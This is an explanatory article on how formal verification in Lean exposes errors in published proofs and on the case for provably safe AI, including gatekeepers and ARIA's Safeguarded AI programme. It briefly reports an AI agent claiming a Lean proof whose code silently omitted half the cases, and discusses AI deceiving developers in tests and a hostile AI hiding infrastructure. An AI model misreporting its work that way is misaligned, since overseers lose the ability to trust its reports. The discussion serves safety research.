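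KAPPA found the known error in all three papers. In one, Henzi and Ziegel compare forecasts using e-values, which behave like the winnings from a fair bet. If the hypothesis under test is true, a stake of $1 has an expected value of at most $1. Henzi and Ziegel claim that this holds whenever the tester stops, but it fails for forecasts made two periods ahead. In KAPPA's counterexample, the tester bets at time 2 on an outcome at time 4, but learns at time 3 what the outcome will be. The tester waits if the bet is going to win, ending with 3/2, and otherwise stops at time 3 with 1. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average is 5/4. KAPPA suggested counting every bet already placed when the tester stops, which is how Henzi and Ziegel corrected the error.

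In the second paper, Arab, Lando and Oliveira study a class of heavy-tailed risks. Their theorem is that splitting a stake among several independent copies of such a risk, instead of putting it all on one, never makes a loss above any given level less likely. Their proof has a sign error. It drops a term that is never positive and treats what remains as a lower bound, when it is actually an upper bound. In one of KAPPA's examples, the faulty step would require a probability to be at least 5/3. The theorem is still true, and KAPPA suggested a repair that is shorter than the published one. One of the preprints that OpenAI withdrew also had a sign error.

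The third paper, by Livingstone and colleagues, is about Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method for drawing random samples from complicated distributions. One corollary covers distributions whose density falls off roughly like e^(−|x|^β). It states that for β > 2 the method does not converge geometrically, meaning that its error does not shrink by a constant factor per step. The paper presents this as a direct consequence of an earlier theorem. One condition of that theorem compares the gradient at two points, one twice as far out as the other. For these distributions, doubling the distance multiplies the gradient by 2^(β−1), and the condition in effect requires this factor to be at least 3. That is true only when β is at least log₂ 6, or about 2.585, so the theorem does not cover values of β between 2 and log₂ 6.

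The paper had therefore not proved its corollary for β between 2 and log₂ 6. KAPPA showed in Lean that the condition fails throughout this range and holds for β at or above log₂ 6. The authors' correction, posted in September 2026, seven years after the paper, gives the same range. It compares points three times as far apart, and the corollary still holds because 3^(β−1) is greater than 3 for every β above 2.

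KAPPA also reported nine problems that the corrections do not mention, two in the forecasting paper and seven in the paper on heavy tails. She and Wang confirmed all nine by hand. Most are missing conditions for edge cases of a definition. For example, three results on heavy tails fail for a quantity that is always 0. Two theorems in that paper are false as printed, although its main result doesn't depend on them.

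Two of the published errors were corrected before the models' training data ended in June 2026, so the models may have been trained on the corrections. The correction to the Monte Carlo paper came later, but She and Wang checked only a few results around the known error in that paper, which made the error easier to find.

### How much KAPPA adds to the model it uses

The three runs took 130 to 171 minutes each and cost $36.36, $65.24 and $36.37, or about $6 for each of the 23 results. She and Wang also gave the papers directly to the stronger of KAPPA's two models. In one test the model worked as an agent that could run Lean, and in the other it answered in a chat without tools.

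| | KAPPA | Agent with Lean | Chat without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results classified correctly, out of 23 | 23 | 20 | 21 |
| Verdicts backed by an unconditional Lean proof of what the paper states | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Verdicts with a hidden assumption, a narrower statement or no Lean evidence | 0 | 6 | 13 |

All three methods found the published error in every paper, so a strong model can often find such errors by reading. The methods differ more in how far a reader can trust the answer. In the forecasting paper, the agent reported that it had proved a theorem in Lean, but its code left out half of the cases and its summary did not mention this. KAPPA avoids such mismatches by having a second agent compare each formal statement with the paper before anyone tries to prove it. It then records a digital fingerprint of the statement, which would reveal any later change.

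The direct agent sometimes did more than KAPPA, as in the Monte Carlo paper, where it proved four of the six outside results that KAPPA had assumed. The comparison also comes from KAPPA's developers, who wrote the answer keys and checked the grades that AI agents assigned. The gap of two or three results in the first row is too small to mean much. There is stronger evidence for KAPPA's other advantage, that it states its assumptions openly.

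### A stability test in particle physics

In 2006 Maniatis and three co-authors published a widely cited test meant to show whether the potential energy in the two-Higgs-doublet model is stable, meaning that it cannot fall without limit. The model adds a second Higgs field to the standard theory of particle physics. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) describes adding the 2006 paper's results to a Lean library of physics. Tooby-Smith chose the paper because it looked easy to formalise and unlikely to contain an error, but its main theorem on stability turned out to be false.

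The energy depends on a direction k, which is a list of three numbers with total length at most 1, and on a size K, which is at least 0. It has the form

V = K·J₂(k) + K²·J₄(k).

Along a single direction, the potential V has a lower bound if J₄ is positive, or if J₄ is 0 and J₂ is not negative. The 2006 paper treats V as stable whenever every direction meets this condition. But each direction has its own lowest energy, and there may be no single lower bound that holds for all of them.

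In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, J₂ = k₂ and J₄ = (1 − k₁)². Every direction passes because J₄ is 0 only when k₁ = 1, and then k₂ must be 0 since the length of k is at most 1. For k = (cos θ, −sin θ, 0) with a small positive angle θ, J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, so the lowest value of V along that direction is −J₂²/(4J₄). This is about −25 for θ = 0.2 and −2,500 for θ = 0.02. As θ approaches 0, the minimum falls without limit, so the potential is unstable.

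The mistake is in the order of two quantifiers. "For every direction there is a limit" is weaker than "there is a single limit that holds for every direction". The two are easy to confuse on paper, but in Lean an author has to write `∀` and `∃` in a definite order, and Lean does not accept a proof of the weaker statement as a proof of the stronger one.

Lean has checked that this potential is unstable and passes the test in every direction. The 2006 theorem is a reworked form of the same test, so it is false too, but this last step is argued in prose and not checked in Lean. Tooby-Smith believes this is the first serious error in a physics paper that formalisation has exposed. The error probably did little damage, because many authors look only at the K² part of the energy, which it does not affect, and the test fails only for potentials on the border between stable and unstable. Tooby-Smith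 also proved a correct replacement in Lean, but it is harder to use because it requires finding one constant that works for all directions.

### Theorems about learning and cause

Some errors arise when later authors repeat a theorem without all its conditions. In actor-critic learning, a form of reinforcement learning, one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Yang's *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* shows that a widely cited convergence theorem for this method is false as commonly retold. The retold version omits the condition that the quantities being learned stay bounded, and without it learning can diverge. Neuroscientists use such algorithms to model how the brain learns from rewards, but they rarely recheck the mathematical convergence proofs they cite.

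A much simpler rule shows why boundedness matters. At step n, the rule subtracts x³/n from a number x. Although each step pushes x towards 0 and the factor 1/n shrinks over time, x may not settle at 0. If x starts at 10, the first step takes it to −990 and the second to about 485 million, because the steps overshoot 0 by more than the shrinking factor can offset.

Yang's Lean code contains 12 complete proofs, three deliberate counterexamples and two proofs that rely on declared axioms, which a companion library proves. The corrected theorem is therefore better supported than the version in circulation. Formal checking is likely to find more errors of this kind. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that two standard learning algorithms converge for problems with finitely many states and actions. Zhang sees a good chance that existing results for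 infinitely many states and actions will need extra assumptions.

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) presents a system that helps authors find and repair errors in their own papers. AI agents first review every statement in ordinary language and propose repairs. The author decides on any repair that would substantially change a main result, and the agents then prove the revised statements in Lean. The developers tried it on three of their own papers:

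- In a paper on optimal transport, the system proved all twelve results as printed.
- In a paper on the effects of treatments during extreme events, five of the seven results were false as printed. Lean accepted repaired versions, and all seven results now have proofs.
- In a paper on neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that no repair could save. Neither was a main result.

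The paper on extreme events gives a formula for the average effect of a treatment when an unobserved shock is very large. In the reviewing agent's counterexample, a coin flip decides who receives the treatment. When the shock is extreme, the treatment has a large effect on those who receive it and would have almost none on the others. Averaged over shocks of all sizes, the two groups would benefit equally, so the paper's assumptions hold. But the formula uses only what happened to people who received the treatment, so it gives 3/2 instead of the true average, 3/4. The repair adds the assumption that both groups would respond alike, on average, to a shock of any given size.

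An AI reviewer found this error before any Lean code existed. The developers do not report whether Lean checked the two refutations in the paper on neural causal models. As in She and Wang's comparison, much of the work of finding errors seems to be careful reading, and Lean then confirms that the repaired theorems hold.

### Two proofs in number theory

People can also find such errors without AI. In *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture*, Tan (2026) describes Redhill, a Lean library written without help from language models. The library formalises a paper by Hölzl, Kleine and Stephan about lists of whole numbers, no two of which share a factor, that add up to 0.

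At one point the paper has to show that 101 and 10y − 1 have no common factor, where y is a large number the paper constructs. It argues that this is true because 101 is prime and 10y − 1 is larger than 101. This does not follow, because a prime can divide a larger number, as 7 divides 21. Tan gives the example y = 11! × 190, which the paper allows and which makes 10y − 1 equal to 75,841,919,999, or 101 × 750,910,099. Making y a multiple of 101 repairs the proof and preserves the theorem, because 10y − 1 is then one less than a multiple of 101.

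Tan found other weaknesses that did not affect the result. One lemma had two unused conditions and a bound stricter than necessary. The arguments about partial sums were "serpentine and highly non-rigorous", and Tan replaced them with a new definition and a few short lemmas. Tan complains that most AI-assisted projects aim only to establish whether their target theorem is true. Such a project could have proved the theorem with a different y without exposing the slip.

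Formalisation can also stop an author from publishing a faulty proof. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist, describes submitting a sixty-page manuscript that claimed to solve a well-known open problem by proving that no 3 × 3 magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to search for a mistake, but thought there almost certainly was one and advised formalising the proof in Lean with the help of AI.

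The argument is by induction on the number of primes of a certain type that divide the entries. Over several months, Lean accepted large parts of it, including the cases with up to two such primes, but not the general step. The manuscript had argued that certain polynomials are not squares, while the proof needed the stronger claim that their values are never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number.

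Fukui says that Lean helped reveal the gap but did not identify it directly. To get Lean to accept the final theorem, Fukui had to write the missing claim as an explicit hypothesis, and then saw that the sixty pages contained no proof of it. Lean has verified that the claim would imply the theorem. Nobody has shown that the claim is false, so the manuscript may be repairable.

### Before 2025

For most of its history, formal checking was slow work for specialists, and its most famous successes confirmed theorems that people already believed. The referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture were reportedly "99% certain" but could not check all the computations, and the formal proof removed the remaining doubt. Formal checking also found some errors, including gaps in published proofs of Arrow's theorem and in textbook arguments about learning. People found others by ordinary reading.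 Fukui recounts that the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky discovered, years after publication, that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. Voevodsky thought such errors survived because nobody checks the hard technical arguments of a trusted author, and he spent his last years on foundations for machine-checked mathematics.

### AI safety papers

Proof assistants do not seem to have overturned a main theorem in any AI safety paper so far. The closest case is in open-source game theory. Duclaux and colleagues, who check their own results in Lean, refuted an example in the 2022 paper by Critch and colleagues. The absence of overturned theorems is weak evidence that the field's theorems are sound, because so few of them have been formally checked.

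Some theorems in AI safety theory have turned out to be false. In 2025 David Lorell and John Wentworth published a result about natural latents, which are variables that summarise what parts of a system have in common. Alignment researchers study them to learn which concepts people and AI systems might share. About six weeks later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that the result was wrong. They found the flaw with a counterexample and ordinary mathematical software, not with a proof assistant. Lorell (2025) reports the mistake and offers a replacement result that measures errors differently.

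Lean became useful afterwards, when Lorell used AI systems to prove a larger theorem that had depended on the faulty result. The theorem limits how much certain errors can grow. The first Lean proof allowed a factor of 1,771, compared with 9 in the original argument. Other people have since proved a factor below 7, also in Lean.

A formalisation can also miss an error. Irving's Lean proof did not expose the flaw in the printed debate protocol, because the proof's model treats ordinary calculation steps the same way as questions to the judge.

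### When the formalisation is at fault

A failed Lean proof does not by itself show that a paper is wrong. The formal statement may differ from the printed one, Mathlib may lack something the proof needs, or the prover may not be good enough.

KAPPA's records include errors in its own formalisations. Its reviewing agent rejected a first draft of one proposition in the heavy-tails paper for three reasons. The draft defined a function differently from the paper. It assumed an outside result that was false as written, which would have made the main theorem vacuous. One step failed only because the drafting agent had chosen the wrong domain, and without the review KAPPA might have attributed the failure to the paper. When KAPPA later checked the corrected Monte Carlo paper, it left one theorem unfinished because an agent had added a condition that is not in the paper, and it recorded this as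 a fault of the formalisation.

A checked counterexample is much stronger evidence of an error than a failed proof. Hours of failed attempts to prove that x² ≥ x might mean only that the prover is weak, but anyone can test x = 1/2 against the printed lemma, with or without Lean. A reader needs to confirm only that the formal statement matches the printed one and that the example meets every condition in the paper. Lean has already checked the calculation, which can be the hardest part when the example is large.

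A counterexample found in Lean still has to be compared with the paper, because the translation may have left out an assumption. Suppose a paper claims that x/x = 1 and takes it for granted that x is not 0. If the translation omits that condition, Lean would accept x = 0 as a counterexample, since it defines 0/0 as 0. A reader who checks the paper would see that the claim was not meant to cover that case.

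The probability of 5/3 refutes one step in the paper on heavy tails, but the theorem is true. In Henzi and Ziegel's paper, the coin example refutes the theorem itself.

### How common such errors are

Tooby-Smith's paper was one of the first research-level physics papers that anyone tried to formalise, and Tooby-Smith draws the "worrying extrapolation" that many others contain similar errors. That may be true, but one case cannot establish a rate. In another study, She and Wang chose papers because they had known errors, and they consider their 42 results, from seven papers, too few to estimate error rates. *PaperFormalizer*'s developers used their own work, and the share of results that were false as printed ranged from none of twelve in one paper to five of seven in another. Authors are also more likely to write up a formalisation that exposes a mistake than one that goes smoothly.

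A better estimate would need a random sample of papers, chosen before anyone had looked for errors in them and checked by following their printed arguments. At KAPPA's prices for research papers, the computing for 100 papers would cost between $3,600 and $6,500. People would then have to confirm the findings by hand, which would probably cost much more. The sample would also have to leave out subjects that Mathlib does not yet cover, and those may have a different error rate.

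The existing cases suggest that most errors can be repaired. Apart from Fukui's proof and the two results on neural causal models, nearly every main error described here has a known repair, usually an added condition or a weaker conclusion. For a safety theorem, though, an added condition can matter as much as a refutation. For example, a convergence guarantee that holds only while the learned quantities stay bounded is little use to someone who cannot show that they stay bounded.

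## What resists formalisation, and the step from a theorem to a real system

Proof assistants can check only claims written in a formal language, and many of the most important claims in AI safety are not yet precise enough for that. A theorem also describes a mathematical model, so applying it to a real system takes further assumptions.

### How ready different claims are

A few safety results already have complete formal proofs. The debate theorem is one, although nobody has shown that real tasks satisfy its conditions.

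Other results have exact statements and written proofs, but Lean lacks the definitions they need. Nayebi's bound on the communication needed for agreement is an example. All its terms are mathematical, so formalising it is mostly labour, and AI systems can do more and more of that work.

The hardest claims to formalise use words that have no agreed definition. One such claim is that a capable AI system might behave well in tests to deceive its developers. A theorem about this needs a definition of deception. Defining it as asserting something the system believes to be false leaves out misleading people with a real photograph shown out of context, a problem that Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* raises about misinformation. A broader definition, acting in order to give someone a false belief, covers the photograph but requires an account of the system's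 purposes and of what other people believe. Even the simpler definition depends on what the system believes, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that beliefs are difficult to extract from a black-box model. "Corrigibility" and "human values" are similarly hard to define. Nayebi's five scores give corrigibility an exact meaning, but other researchers may not accept it.

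According to the Manifund proposal, the field lacks good definitions more than it lacks proofs, which would put most of the field in this last group. A common reply is that people improve definitions by trying to formalise them. Li's structure for aligned AI supports this reply, because the code made it possible to see that its safety constraint excludes no agent. Researchers could also test a definition of deception by listing cases that should and shouldn't count and proving that the definition sorts them correctly. This can expose a bad definition but doesn't supply a good one. There is also a risk that people will settle on a definition because it is easy to prove things about.

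### The argument for provable safety

Some researchers hope that proofs could make AI systems themselves safe. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) call this the only path to controllable AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly every task. They write, "No matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible." Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of designs they call guaranteed safe AI. Each design has a specification of acceptable effects, a model of the world, and a verifier that produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

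The argument has four premises:

1. People can write down the safety property.
2. The model of the world is accurate enough.
3. Someone can prove that the system has the property in that model.
4. The deployed system is the one in the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. They reason that computers have finitely many states, so by Gödel's completeness theorem any safety property that has no proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find a way to do it.

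If the axioms describe a machine completely, every true safety property of the machine has a proof. The proof may be hopelessly long, since even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. True properties of the world outside the machine don't always have proofs. If the axioms about human biology are incomplete, for example, a safety property may be true in the real world but have no proof, because it fails in some imaginary world that also fits the axioms.

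### Writing down the property

The first premise is most plausible for narrow properties. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers already write specifications for robots, drones and medical devices.

The properties people care about most are much harder to specify. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every context. They accept that "harm" is vague and warn that a measurable substitute may work in ordinary situations but fail once a powerful system optimises for it.

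The difficulty arises even when only software is involved. In the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, one commenter thinks that programmers could eventually prove a program almost perfectly secure against attack, but that proving it poses no threat to others is harder. A series of innocent-looking requests might trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, and nobody can include the code of every system on the internet in the specification.

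Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision even if they can't define what it means for a car's camera software to recognise every object correctly. They add that AI systems could propose specifications and find cases where two candidates conflict. Their last reply is that most other approaches to AI safety have to formalise their goals too, which is a fair answer to rival proposals but doesn't make the first premise true.

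Omohundro replied to Dickson in the same discussion with a narrower goal: protecting infrastructure such as software, cryptography and computer chips against attacks by AI. This makes the first premise much easier to satisfy, but the conclusion that the AI itself is safe no longer follows. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this problem was "potentially huge" and expected the risk to be greatest before all AI systems run on proven infrastructure.

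### Modelling the world

Engineers can build good models of environments they know or control, such as those of aircraft controllers. A model can also include its own uncertainty. Suppose someone has proved that a system is safe for n steps in the model, and the model goes wrong with probability at most ε per step. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% over 100 steps but only about 37% over 1,000.

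Formalising this small calculation would reveal a missing hypothesis. The limit ε has to apply to the chance of an error at each step given that there has been none so far. Without this condition, the bound can fail. Suppose there are two steps and a coin flip decides which one the model gets wrong. The chance of an error at each step is 1/2, so with ε = 1/2 the formula gives a probability of safety of at least 1/4. The actual probability is 0, because the model never gets both steps right.

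Dickson argues that the most serious threats are far too complex to model. Predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple cell with 2 billion atoms, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data needed for such a simulation are also missing. Google researchers took years to map one millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain at the same resolution would take about 1.4 million petabytes. A critic's talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise calls such biological models "wildly past the state of the art".

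A comment on Dickson's essay calls this objection a straw man, because proving that a DNA synthesiser refuses to make certain known pathogens doesn't require simulating a human body. That is correct for a fixed list, but a fixed list would not cover new pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a system that could verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit, and Dickson's objection applies in full to that proposal.

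The critics and Omohundro also disagree about physics. Omohundro holds that known physical laws completely describe ordinary life, and that the engineering disciplines have models grounded in those laws. A commenter replied that nobody has worked out from the laws alone how water freezes, and that engineers usually rely on measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues seem to settle the matter for safety in a footnote, where they note that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. Ben Goertzel had an older worry, quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant, but this seems minor by comparison.

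Dalrymple and colleagues also give the critics a more general reply: if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This argument is only partly convincing. An attacker needs to predict the results of one plan, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do. Powerful AI will also create situations unlike those that people used to build the model.

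One practical safeguard is to monitor the system and switch to a simpler backup if the model's predictions fail. The model then has to be right only long enough for the backup to take over. This should work well for a car that can slow down and stop, but a backup can't undo the release of a pathogen.

### Finding the proof

The third premise has gained the most support since 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI systems to become good at finding proofs soon, and they have. People can check those proofs without trusting the AI.

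The main objection is that it may be impossible to prove much about large neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree. They find the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification and expect that powerful verified systems will generally not be neural networks. Instead, people would train a network, extract the algorithm it has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code and prove that code correct. In their view, networks are powerful because they are easy to train, and ordinary code could run the finished algorithm just as well.

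In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small network that learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the network into Python code, and a proof in Dafny, a language for verified programs, showed that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Addition has a short algorithm and an obvious specification, but a language model's knowledge may have neither, in which case code extracted from the model could be as hard to understand as the model itself. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also argues that using verified software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

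Dalrymple and colleagues propose a better way around the problem by checking what the network produces. An untrusted AI could propose a plan for running a power grid, along with a proof that the plan keeps every line within its safe load. A "gatekeeper" would carry out the plan only if the proof passed. The network could remain a black box, because the proof would be about the plan. However, this approach depends even more on the world model. It is also hard to see what proof could accompany a chatbot's advice to a stranger.

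Omohundro argues that designers need to verify only the programs they have designed for verification. This seems to be a sound reply to critics who sometimes object that, because of the halting problem, no program can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe.

### Matching the proof to the machine

Engineers used a formal verification tool to show that the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover would not fail because of bugs in its own code. The proof didn't cover the landing itself or a short circuit in the computer. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

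Dickson also asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that it matches the machine described in the proof, since it might have a manufacturing defect or a back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that runs only code with a valid proof and erases its cryptographic keys if sensors detect tampering. This could make cheating much harder, but people would still have to trust the factory, the sensors and the physical model of the chip. Dickson expects that continuous inspections would be needed and that AI companies would be unlikely to accept them. An outside party needs good reason to believe that a proof is about the system in question "and not some other system".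 Ammann treats how to provide this as an open question in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the plan for a British research programme.

The problem is more manageable for ordinary software. *AutoSpec* (2026) warns that an AI may change a program's meaning when translating it into a verification language. It therefore relies on Aeneas, which mechanically translates Rust programs into Lean. The Lean theorem is then about Aeneas's translation of the code that runs.

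### AI systems that write verified code

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines "vericoding" as writing both a program and a proof that it meets a given formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs). Most tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the languages more fairly by testing the same 77 classic algorithms in all three.

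| Test | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursuc and colleagues, solved by at least one of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| Bursuc and colleagues, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| Zhao and colleagues, same algorithms in each language | 40% | 25% | 8% |

Dafny and Verus use automatic solvers for much of the proof, while Lean usually needs an explicit proof. The models had also been trained less on proving facts about programs in Lean than on proving mathematical theorems.

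These results are already out of date. In October 2026, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues reported in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* that their system, EasyProver, which uses an off-the-shelf Anthropic model, had proved or refuted the formal statements for all 77 AlgoVeri tasks in Lean. The result isn't directly comparable with the 8%, because EasyProver works on a fixed statement and doesn't have to write the program.

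Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test. An AI wrote Rust solutions to programming puzzles, Aeneas translated them into Lean, and another AI wrote statements about the translated programs. Given 30 minutes per statement, EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements. It had previously proved 669 of 672 university competition problems in mathematics. Real code is harder partly because its numbers have limited size. A proof has to show that no addition overflows and that no loop reads past the end of a list, details a mathematician would ignore. The researchers also ran each Rust program and its Lean translation on the same test inputs and kept only the pairs that agreed, which is good evidence, but not proof, that the two match.

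Larger projects remain difficult. *Vero* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write multi-module projects and prove them correct. The best system completed 27 of the 43 projects, and ten were not completed by any system.

Specifications are a weak point here too. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had a specification that was too weak, and another 15% had one that was badly translated. *P³* (2026) reports that agents sometimes meet a specification with code too slow to use. For example, a specification for Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two, may not limit running time. A program that recalculates both earlier numbers every time would satisfy it, but would need about 10²¹ function calls to find the hundredth number.

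### Proofs about trained networks

Researchers can also prove things about a trained network directly, but so far only about very small networks or very narrow properties. Gross and colleagues' *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) studies single-layer, attention-only transformers (the type of network behind language models) whose task is to output the largest of K numbers.

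Running such a network on every input could prove how accurate it is. If each input is a list of four numbers from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million possible inputs, which a computer can check. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts that are 1,000 words or fragments long, which is too many to check.

A good explanation of the network can shorten the proof. Suppose researchers think the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and then copies it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier program that takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy. If the explanation is right, the program can check attention and copying separately instead of trying every list. A better explanation raises the guaranteed accuracy or shortens the proof, so the method also tests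 how well researchers understand the network.

Gross and colleagues found that understanding how a model works shortened their proofs, but small errors that the explanation didn't cover added up. If 100 leftover terms could each shift the result by 0.1, a proof must allow for a total shift of 10. If the signs of those shifts were random, the total would usually be around 1. The researchers suggest estimating the typical case instead, which would give up the worst-case guarantee.

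A one-layer network of this kind that handles 64 symbols and represents each with 32 numbers has about 8,000 adjustable weights. Some openly released language models have a trillion, more than a hundred million times as many. They also have many layers and other components that Gross and colleagues left for later work.

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) brings the definition of a network, its execution and proofs about it into Lean. It supports interval bounds, which track the range each value can take. If an input x lies between 0.9 and 1.1, then 2x − 1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Repeating this through the network limits the final output, but the limits can be far too loose. If a later step subtracts 2x − 1 from itself, the answer is always 0, but interval bounds allow anything from −0.4 to 0.4. TorchLean also supports affine bounds, which record how each value depends on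 the input and avoid this particular error.

TorchLean covers rounded arithmetic as well as exact arithmetic, which matters because a proof about real numbers may not hold for a computer that rounds them. Calculations on graphics cards run outside Lean, behind an explicit boundary, so users still have to trust them. Proving a limit on a network's output also falls far short of proving that the network doesn't deceive anyone.

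### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has tried to put provable safety into practice. Its Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work through a gatekeeper, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

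In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the task. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary abilities anyway. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, £18 million moved from training AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and verification. In a plan dated May 2026, Ammann adds that the programme also changed course because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

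The programme now starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An earlier American programme provides a good precedent. Its verified components, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

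All four premises are much easier to satisfy for a firewall than for a general AI agent, because a firewall's task is narrow, its inputs are digital, and its designers can write it with verification in mind. Even *Formal Verification is Overrated* broadly supports using AI to build verified software, though not as a substitute for work on AI safety. The new plan is more realistic than the old one, but most of its benefit would come from protecting other systems against AI rather than from showing that an AI is safe.

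Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, transport and medical devices, and the programme is due to end in late 2027. The plan depends on AI systems to do much of the proving, so Ammann lists as an open question whether the most advanced models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".
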